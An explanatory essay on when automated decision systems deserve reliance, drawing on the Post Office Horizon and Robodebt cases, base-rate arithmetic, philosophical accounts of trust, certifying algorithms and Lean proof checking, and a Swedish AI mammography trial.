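# When AI decision systems can be trusted, and whether their makers can judge them

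## Automated decision systems and the people who must judge them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or situation, or produces a score or recommendation that largely determines that decision. Welfare agencies use these systems to look for fraud, banks to grant or refuse credit, and hospitals to rank patients by risk. Some cars use them to steer. The people affected can seldom check the result, and those best able to check it often stand to gain or lose from what they find. Much of this difficulty had already arisen in a British scandal over accounting software.

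### The Post Office Horizon case

From 1999 the state-owned British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a program built by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed managers who run most branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch ought to hold. If the till held less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference, but sometimes no money was missing. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that bugs in the original program and in its 2010 successor, Horizon Online, occasionally produced "illusory" gains and losses.

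The Post Office treated many of these losses as crimes and brought many of the prosecutions itself. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 subpostmasters convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous eleven years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996. That is more than six times as many convictions a year, and such a jump after a change of software might have made someone suspect the software. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number of wrongful convictions at around 1,000. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

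Williams was satisfied that some employees at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about the illusory figures in Horizon Online. He also found that senior Post Office staff knew, or at the very least should have known, that the older version of Horizon could err. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to the Inquiry, as quoted by RTÉ. Later volumes will address how senior the people who knew were, and when they knew. Participants did not expect those volumes before September 2026, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

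The rules of evidence have favoured the prosecution since 2000, when courts in England and Wales began to presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacement in 1997. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the current presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not. If a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that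 it was working properly. But showing even that much takes skills that the subpostmasters lacked, as they were neither computing experts nor forensic accountants, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, connects the legal presumption that computers are reliable with an older common-law rule about mechanical instruments. The analogy is poor because a stopped clock is wrong for everybody who looks at it, whereas a large accounting program can work in almost every branch and fail in a few. The effect of the presumption itself is less certain than its critics sometimes suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. It probably had an indirect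 effect, by settling in advance who had to look for the fault.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to confine any change to software-generated evidence, such as the output of accounting programs or fraud detectors, and to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, moved an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption. It would also have required the court to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable where a party could reasonably challenge it. She withdrew the amendment on 10 March. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a transcript published by Parallel Parliament, shows that peers expected the government to act through court rules and guidance to prosecutors instead.

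Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that this left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place. He also relayed a letter in which the minister said that in France the evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that in Germany a system must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on its output. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included computer evidence, but under an item about compliance with the existing conditions for admitting it.

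### From input to action

Horizon became a decision system when investigators, and then courts, relied on its balance to settle whether money was missing, although nobody had designed it to decide who was a thief. Whether something is a decision system depends on how people use its output, so even a spreadsheet can qualify, while an elaborate model doesn't if everyone ignores it.

Suppose an imaginary agency screens housing benefit claims for fraud. A claimant fills in a form with her income, her address and the members of her household. The system matches her name to tax records and earlier claims, occasionally picking up another person's records by mistake. It uses all this to compute a score from 0 to 1, say 0.83, and flags the claim if the score is above a threshold the agency has already chosen, say 0.7. An official sees the flag, usually in a long list of others, and either writes to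 the claimant for documents or stops the payment. In some agencies, the system sends the letter automatically, without an official reviewing the claim.

A wrong outcome can begin at any point along that path. When people ask whether a system is accurate, they usually mean only the score. The agency sets the threshold, and it is also the agency's choice to stop someone's payments when asking them a question would have been enough.

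### Written rules and learned rules

In many automated decision systems, people wrote the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was one such system. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher and the person could not show why, the agency demanded money back.

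Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other thirteen fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Averaging the year's A$26,000 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation treats all thirteen truthful declarations as false. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt resting on averaging alone had no basis in law, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

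Robodebt's program faithfully carried out a rule that was wrong. Horizon was meant to do ordinary bookkeeping, but its code sometimes failed to do it. A critic could state Robodebt's rule in one sentence and see, without running a single test, that it would misjudge people with irregular work. To find Horizon's faults, somebody had to look at the code or at the record of what it had done.

In other systems, nobody writes the rule. The US standards agency NIST, quoted by the trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026), defines machine learning as building and using computer systems that change in response to data so as to become more accurate. To detect benefit fraud, a developer might collect several years of old claims, each labelled with whether investigators found fraud. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model's scores match the labels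 as closely as possible. The rule now lies in those numbers, which may run to billions, and even the developer may be unable to explain why a given claim scored 0.83. The labels are another weakness, because they record what investigators found, which is not always what happened. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, also learns from data.

Lawmakers have had trouble deciding whether learned systems need rules of their own. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) set out a proposed rule that would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the standard that already governs expert testimony. AAJ objected that the committee had started from the problems of machine learning and then chosen a term that covered far more. That may be a fair criticism of the drafting, but Horizon and Robodebt did not use machine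 learning, so a rule confined to it would have covered neither.

### Who can see what

The committee had in mind a witness who has used a program but "knows little or nothing about its reliability". That describes many deployers, the organisations that use a system. The developer is the organisation that builds the system, the decision subject is the person the decision is about, and an assessor is anyone whose job is to judge whether the system is fit for its purpose. One body can hold several of these roles, as the Australian government did with Robodebt.

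A developer can see the code, any training data, the results of its own tests and the faults that customers report, but often cannot see what happened to a person after the system produced a figure. The deployer sees thousands of outputs and their consequences but may have no access to the code, so its staff can sincerely vouch for a system without knowing how it works.

People subject to automated decisions see very little of the system, but they know their own case better than anyone. A subpostmaster knew whether she had taken the money, but she could not see other branches' accounts, which made it hard to tell a software fault from her own mistake. In the same debate on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person caught by a glitch could make a case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

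Assessors may be regulators, auditors, judges or the developer's own test team, and they depend on the evidence others give them. Criminal courts convicted people on Horizon's figures for years. In 2019 the High Court heard a civil claim by about 550 subpostmasters and found that the original Horizon had not been reliable. The court had expert witnesses and Fujitsu's own log of known errors before it. The judges in the criminal trials were not obviously less able, but they had seen less evidence.

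### Error rates and base rates

An assessor can judge a system by counting its mistakes if there are enough cases, but the counts are easy to misread. In an invented example, a system screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
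| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The system correctly classifies 1,800 fraudulent claims and 93,100 honest ones, which makes it 94.9% accurate. But only 1,800 of the 6,700 claims it flags, or 27%, are fraudulent, so nearly three out of four people it flags have done nothing wrong.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest yields more flags than a high success rate among the dishonest. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of fraud that the system catches (its sensitivity) and f for the share of honest claims that it flags (its false positive rate). The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision, is then

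precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

which here comes to 0.018 / 0.067, or 27%. If the agency ran the same system, with the same s and f, on a group in which one claim in five was fraudulent, 82% of its flags would be correct. Where one claim in 500 was fraudulent, the figure would be about 3%. A developer who reports sensitivity and false positive rate has therefore not yet told a deployer how far to believe a flag.

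Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate on these claims, more accurate than the real system, but it would catch no fraud.

The system is still useful, because a flag raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 27%, and only about one unflagged claim in 470 is fraudulent. A flag justifies asking a claimant for payslips, but not stopping the rent money, since stopping it for every flagged claim would cut off 4,900 honest households. The agency could raise its threshold to spare some of them, but it would then miss more of the fraud.

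The agency may also never find out its own error rates. It investigates only the claims the system flags, so it won't find the 200 frauds the system missed unless someone checks a sample of the rest. If officials treat a flag as proof, they will also miss the 4,900 false alarms and count them as detected fraud. The Post Office was in a similar position. As long as it took each conviction as confirmation that a subpostmaster had stolen, it could not learn from its own records how often Horizon was wrong.

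The same arithmetic counts against the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Prosecutors picked out shortfalls from Horizon's figures, and if few subpostmasters steal, even a rare fault can account for a large share of those shortfalls. This holds even though most of Horizon's figures were presumably right and a court could fairly say that such programs usually work.

So an official who sees a flag on the screen needs to know more than that the system is 95% accurate. When is the official justified in relying on the system, that is, in acting as if it will perform as needed? Can the people who built it tell whether it deserves that reliance, when they see so much of it but also want the answer to be yes? What can outsiders add, if they have no stake in the result but must ask the builders for the evidence?

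## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

An official who stops a housing payment because a screening system flagged the claim is relying on that system, whether she has great faith in it or dislikes it but has two hundred other claims to get through. Simion and Kelp (2023) note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some extra factor, and there is a large literature on what that factor might be. Trustworthiness is how fit the system is for someone to rely on for a stated task under stated conditions, whether or not the official trusts it.

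### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the later debate starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier, a moral philosopher, separated trust from mere reliance by looking at what happens when each fails. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not his goodwill. Trust depends on goodwill, and Baier first defines it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill.

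Baier then describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something she values and usually leaves the other some discretion in looking after it. That discretion has limits, so a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well.

People often have to rely on what they do not trust. Baier's example is a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers with nowhere else to go still shop there, perhaps counting on the new security guards to deter the poisoner.

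On this view, a subpostmaster whose till didn't match Horizon's figure could be disappointed in Horizon, but only the Post Office could betray her. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025), which applies Baier's distinction to robots, ties betrayal to self-interest and an intention to harm. Under Baier's broader wording, an investigator who wished the subpostmaster no harm but did not care whether she was guilty would also have failed her trust.

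### Well-placed trust

Policymakers often aim to increase trust in AI, arguing that people will otherwise turn down systems that would help them. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected in general to making more trust a goal. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust. O'Neill would aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy.

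In *What makes a Good Auditor*, a lecture on trust and audit, O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, although misplaced trust can be very valuable to a swindler. Opinion polls cannot show whether trust is well placed, because they record attitudes, which may have little to do with the evidence. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. A patient still has to decide whether to trust a particular doctor, usually about a particular claim or promise. She needs evidence of the doctor's honesty, competence and reliability, which is hard to get, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

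If O'Neill is right, a benefits agency should want its officials to act on the kinds of flags that are usually right and question the rest, rather than simply trust the screening system more. Whether people can do this is an empirical question. The evidence will never be complete, and O'Neill does not expect it to be. In another lecture, published by the University of Cambridge, she said that "we don't need to trust" where we have guarantees or proofs.

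### The argument that people can only rely on AI

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed that people should be able to trust the technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that trusting the technology is impossible. The argument concerns narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

1. Trusting someone to do something involves being confident that they will do it, believing them competent, and being vulnerable if they fail. Relying on them can involve all of this too.
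2. What trust adds is an expectation about motive. The person who trusts expects the other to act out of goodwill, or out of a commitment to their relationship, and this is why a failure can be a betrayal.
3. Only something that can feel and care can act out of goodwill.
4. Only something that people can fairly blame can have a commitment of this kind.
5. An AI system cannot feel or care, and when it does harm the blame belongs to the people who developed, deployed or used it.
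6. So people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and it can be reliable but not trustworthy.

Some philosophers would reject the claim about motive. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is simply a prediction that someone will perform, and an AI system can easily meet that standard. Ryan answers with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to say they trust him.

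The premise that AI cannot care or be blamed may not hold for every future system. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) leaves that possibility open. It ties honesty to trust and concludes that honesty applies only to AI systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. The premise seems true of a benefit screener or a credit score, so for these systems the argument depends on the claim about motive.

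Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, argue that the claim that trust requires the possibility of betrayal conflicts with how people talk. We say we trust our own nearly new, well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's old wreck. Cars cannot betray us, so if the claim is true, everyone who talks this way is mistaken. But *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (2026), on doctors' use of AI, also appeals to ordinary usage and reaches the opposite conclusion, that we rely on a bridge and trust a colleague. Ordinary usage therefore probably can't settle the question.

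Kelp and Simion's better argument borrows a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. Others may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but he owes them nothing, and they have no right to feel betrayed if he stops. Trust therefore differs from reliance because it involves expecting something that a person owes us, beyond merely predicting what they will do. Kelp and Simion add that norms govern machines too, since a machine is supposed to work in a certain way, and infer that a machine could betray us. This inference seems too quick. A buyer is entitled to expect a new kettle to boil water, but if it doesn't, her complaint is against the shop that sold it.

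### Trusting the people, or redefining the word

Ryan accepts trust in people and organisations. For example, someone bidding on eBay relies on the website to work and trusts the company to deal with scammers. Song, in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), uses this distinction to define trustworthy AI, which requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions around it. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, likewise treat trustworthiness as a property of a network that includes people, and call artefacts trustworthy only by analogy.

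Kelp and Simion object that a network can do systematic injustice to some group even when everyone in it means well and every machine works. Robodebt came close to this, since its debts would have been unlawful even if every clerk had meant well. A network definition therefore has to cover the network's rules as well as its members and machines.

Simion and Kelp's own definition drops the requirement of goodwill. Something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions. Its design function is whatever its designer intended it to do. It may also have an etiological function, which is the useful thing its kind has done in the past that explains why the kind still exists. A knife has the function of cutting in both senses.

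A system's design function can conflict with its etiological function. Suppose a developer builds a cancer-detection system that, by design, cannot recognise the most common tumours. It does everything its designer intended, but cancer-detection systems exist because they find tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design function when they conflict, so the system is untrustworthy. This result is attractive because it means a developer cannot make a poor system trustworthy by writing a modest specification.

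Choi, a critic of Kelp and Simion, denies that a function creates any obligation. Kelp and Simion reply that a machine falls short only if it fails while functioning normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has violated no obligation. This reply limits the obligation but does not fully explain where it comes from. It may be enough to say that there is a right way for the machine to work, and that people will suffer if it works otherwise.

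Other writers apply the word "trust" to machines but define it less demandingly. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* reports that Ferrario and colleagues define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. A radiologist trusts the software in this sense if she has stopped looking at the scans it clears. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI*, points out that reserving trust for agents also limits our ability to distrust things that are not agents. Yet it seems to make sense for a claimant to say that she distrusts a screening system.

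*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on African philosophical traditions, argues that legality, robustness and technical reliability are essential but insufficient for genuine trust, which people build over time through a moral relationship. This is a plausible account of trust between a patient and a clinic, but it is less clear what it would require of the software itself.

Much of this dispute is about wording, since what Ryan calls a system's reliability is close to what others call its trustworthiness. Ryan's practical worry is that talk of trustworthy AI lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. The worry is reasonable, but people can call a car untrustworthy and still sue its manufacturer.

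### Trust that a contract will hold

Whichever word one prefers, the official still needs to know what exactly she is counting on the system to do. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, written with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg, require an explicit answer, which they call a contract. A contract here is any stated behaviour that a user expects of a system, such as "ranks claims by their likelihood of fraud" or "does not discriminate by race". Their definitions are these:

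- A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it.
- A person trusts a system to a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust.
- Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In that case, changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change her trust.

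They use the word "trust" instead of "reliance" because people attribute intentions to AI, even though it has none.

Whether a system can be trusted can depend on how the contract is stated. A credit-scoring model that is right only half the time should not be trusted to score applicants in general. But if an explanation reveals that the model is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about the others, a loan officer can trust it for that group, even though its performance has not changed. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on this idea and calls the full set of contracts for a system its trustworthiness profile.

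The causal condition excludes trust that has the wrong source. A large budget may buy a developer both an accurate model and an attractive interface. If a user trusts the model because of the interface, making the model worse would not change her trust, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Jacovi and Miller propose testing for this by measuring users' trust, secretly handicapping the model or replacing it with a perfect one, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

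The result of that experiment is a matter of degree, whereas the definition is all or nothing. An official might stop trusting the system only if it began to flag every claim. She would meet the definition because her trust responds to the system's performance, but it would respond far too late to be much use.

### Four cases

A traveller looks at a station clock that stopped yesterday at ten past three. It happens to be ten past three, and she catches her train. On Baier's and Ryan's accounts, she relied on the clock but did not trust it. On Simion and Kelp's account, the clock is untrustworthy even when it is right, because it has no disposition to show the right time. If we stretch Jacovi and Miller's definitions to cover clocks, her trust is unwarranted because it could not have been caused by an ability to keep the contract, which the clock lacks. O'Neill would presumably call the trust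 ill placed, although it did no harm. A definition based only on results would miss these distinctions. According to Jacovi and Miller, sociologists count trust between people as justified if nobody betrayed it, and by that standard the traveller's trust in the clock was justified.

Software can also be right by accident, like a stopped clock. If a fraud detector never flags anyone, an official who watches it clear fifty honest claims in a row will have no sign that it is useless. In a milder case, the clock works perfectly, but the traveller trusts it because of its brass case. Her trust is appropriate because the clock is accurate, even though that accuracy is not why she trusts it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for such cases by accepting that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

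Next, suppose the benefits agency has an accurate screening system but lies about how it uses it. It tells claimants that a flag leads only to a request for payslips, but to meet a savings target, the agency stops payments to everyone flagged. Baier and Ryan can easily describe this as a case where the software is reliable and the agency has betrayed people. On Song's definition, the AI is untrustworthy because the people around it are untrustworthy.

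Simion and Kelp have to call the system trustworthy at detecting fraud, and they accept such results. Carter, another critic, gave the example of YouTube's recommender, which might be perfectly disposed to keep people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as a man who promptly carries out his boss's killings is a trustworthy gang member. They say morality bears on whether and how we should use such a system. Their answer is consistent, but a claimant would learn little about what will happen to her from a certificate of trustworthiness in their sense.

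In Jacovi and Miller's theory, whether trust in the system is warranted depends on the contract it is trusted to keep. The system can keep "ranks claims by their likelihood of fraud" but not "a flag leads only to a question", because the agency decides what follows a flag. They treat trust in a developer as trust between people, which their definition of warranted trust does not cover, and trust in the agency presumably belongs there too. Their theory therefore does not cover what the claimant most needs to know, which is whether a flag will lead only to a question. O'Neill's approach is better here because the claimant would judge the agency's promise separately from its accuracy figures.

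Suppose a claimant thinks the system is bad but needs the money, and the agency accepts no other kind of application. She is like Baier's customer at the poisoned shop, of whom Baier writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Ryan also notes that AI makes people vulnerable even when they never chose to hand anything over to it. Jacovi and Miller would deny that the claimant trusts the system, because she does not perceive it as trustworthy. In their credit-scoring example, they speak of applicants' trust only where applicants have a choice about using the model. The claimant's distrust cannot protect her as a shopper's distrust of a brand can, because she has no other way to apply.

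Simion and Kelp's verdict on the system doesn't depend on whether the applicant had a choice. They do think that credit-scoring systems have an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why a lender rejected them, and the same reasoning would apply to her. An agency cannot cite the number of applications it receives as proof of public trust. O'Neill similarly objects to an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

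Suppose a doctor adopts a diagnostic system because its packaging carries a seal that reads "independently certified", but the vendor made the seal itself and nobody tested the system. For Simion and Kelp, the system's trustworthiness depends on how well it finds disease, not on the seal. Kelp and Simion add that trustworthiness alone does not make trust permissible, just as truth alone does not make a belief justified. For Baier and Ryan, the doctor relied on the software but trusted the vendor, who betrayed that trust even if the software works well.

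Jacovi and Miller would class the doctor's trust as unwarranted, like trust based on an attractive interface, because the vendor could make the system worse without losing the seal. They accept that non-experts can gain warranted trust from an expert's opinion, so a seal can warrant trust if it depends on the system's quality. O'Neill thinks an audit is not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. A seal is worth having only if the assessor would have withheld it from a worse system. A hospital could start by asking how many systems the assessor has turned down.

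## What justifies relying on an automated decision

When a system flags a claim, an official could have several kinds of reason to act on the flag. She might be able to check that the answer is right, know that the system has usually been right, understand how it works, or have the word of someone she has reason to believe. In practice people combine these reasons, but each needs different evidence and fails in a different way.

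### Checking the answer

For some problems, a program can supply a proof along with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input x and return an output y and a witness w, which is evidence that y is the right output for x. A second program, the checker, is usually much simpler. It reads x, y and w, and accepts y only if w proves that y is correct.

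Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the host has to take the answer on trust. A certifying program that outputs yes also returns a seating plan, which the host can compare with her list of quarrels. If the output is no, the program returns a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Neighbours in the ring must sit at different tables, so the tables alternate, but because the number is odd, the last guest ends up at the same table as the first, with whom he has quarrelled. The host has to understand why the ring makes the seating impossible, but she doesn't need to know how the program found it.

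This protects her even if the algorithm is wrong. LEDA, a widely used software library, had a routine that tested whether one could draw a network without crossing lines. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, the routine contained an error that surfaced only after years of intensive use. LEDA's developers adopted certifying algorithms around 1995. After that, as *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out, a wrong answer could go unnoticed only if the checker missed it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives a method for formally verifying the checkers. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but many problems still had none.

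The AI-generated mathematics of 2026 relies on a similar division of labour. In Lean, a proof assistant, a core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that AI wrote Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is too long for people to read, but they don't need to read it if the kernel works.

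In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, as skybrian relays in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean (2026) acknowledged that a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. A separately written checker did not have this bug, though it had a different one. People can reduce the risk of accepting a false proof by running several independent checkers.

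A wrong theorem statement is harder to catch. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A human expert would spot that error. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system proved, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code stated it, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that it did.

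The Navier–Stokes result raised two more versions of this problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem stands because Lean checked a proof of it, but anyone who relies on the written proof is relying on something Lean never checked. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole, and checking a proof can't establish whether its theorem is the one people wanted.

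Most decisions about people have no such check. A witness has to settle the question from the input and output alone, but whether a claimant has hidden a job depends on facts that are not on her form. Whether a borrower will repay depends on the future, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will find out. Sometimes people disagree about what the right answer is, as with who most deserves a flat. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, Dwork and Minow (2022) list the lack of "ground truth" for measuring learned algorithms among the sources of public distrust.

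Parts of a decision can still be checked, such as the arithmetic or whether a tax record belongs to the right person. Yet a certifying version of Robodebt would have correctly proved that someone's average income exceeded what she had declared, even though this did not show that she owed a debt.

### Going by the track record

When nobody can check an individual answer, people usually rely on how often the system has been right. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops this into a theory called computational reliabilism. The paper focuses on computer simulations, which take far too many steps for any person to follow. If justification required following the steps, scientists could never be justified in believing a simulation's results.

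Durán and Formanek take their answer from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A person can know that an espresso machine makes good coffee without knowing how it works. On their account, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if the person holds it because of the simulation and the simulation is reliable. Reliability is a tendency, so neither one lucky success nor one failure settles whether a process is reliable.

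Four kinds of evidence can support a claim of reliability. The first combines verification, which shows that the program correctly implements the intended mathematics, with validation, which shows that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and check whether they agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The third is the history of successes and failures. The fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

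Each of these methods has to be reliable too. A validation study could use bad measurements, for example. Durán and Formanek therefore want researchers to give reasons for trusting their methods, but they admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. This gap in the theory is probably not serious for an agency, which has to stop asking for reasons at some point whatever theory it holds.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and tests it on a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. They trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and reported roughly 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had learned some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán still denies that its output could justify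 believing that someone is a criminal, because high accuracy without sound science behind it does not make an algorithm reliable.

That verdict seems right, but it is awkward for a theory that defines reliability as producing mostly true outputs. If the network were right about 95% of new faces, a reliabilist ought to accept its results. A better reason to reject them is that accuracy on those photographs is poor evidence of accuracy elsewhere, and Durán doubts in a footnote that the figure would hold on a larger and more diverse set. The labels are also suspect, because they recorded who was convicted or wanted, not who had committed a crime. A model trained on the convictions of subpostmasters would have looked very accurate by reproducing Horizon's errors.

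Other critics accept the theory for the sake of argument but ask how widely a good record applies, since it was achieved by a particular version of a system in a particular place. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a diagnostic system that has learned to suspect serious cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, and the system overstates the danger for everyone who lives there. The usual remedy is to retrain the system on new data, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that an updated system may give a different diagnosis for a patient with the same symptoms and history, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better.

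Hatherley also questions the advice to defer to the doctor or the machine, whichever is more reliable. A system might outperform doctors across the whole population but do worse than them for patients with a certain disease or in a certain town, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. This is a real difficulty, but it matters less where the deployer can measure performance separately for the groups it serves.

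*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can fail to give knowledge, and compares its outputs to beliefs based only on statistical evidence. If 95 of the 100 people in a cinema sneaked in, a person picked at random from the audience is 95% likely to have done so, but most people would be reluctant to fine that person on this evidence alone. An agency can reasonably use probabilities to decide whom to question, but the example suggests that punishment needs evidence about the individual.

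### The Swedish mammography trial

Véliz and colleagues argue that only a randomised trial can reveal overtreatment, such as surgery on a tumour that would never have caused harm. Very few decision systems have been tested in one. The largest such trial may be one of breast screening in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

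In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system sorted scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. After 19 exclusions, the control group had 52,872 women and the AI group had 53,043, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

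The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were discovered before the next round or within two years. This rate matters because a system can always find more cancers by flagging more scans, while interval cancers show what it missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
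| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if it raised interval cancers by less than 20%. It met that criterion, with an observed ratio of 0.88 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1, but it did show a statistically significant gain in sensitivity. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises earlier results from the same trial, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected.

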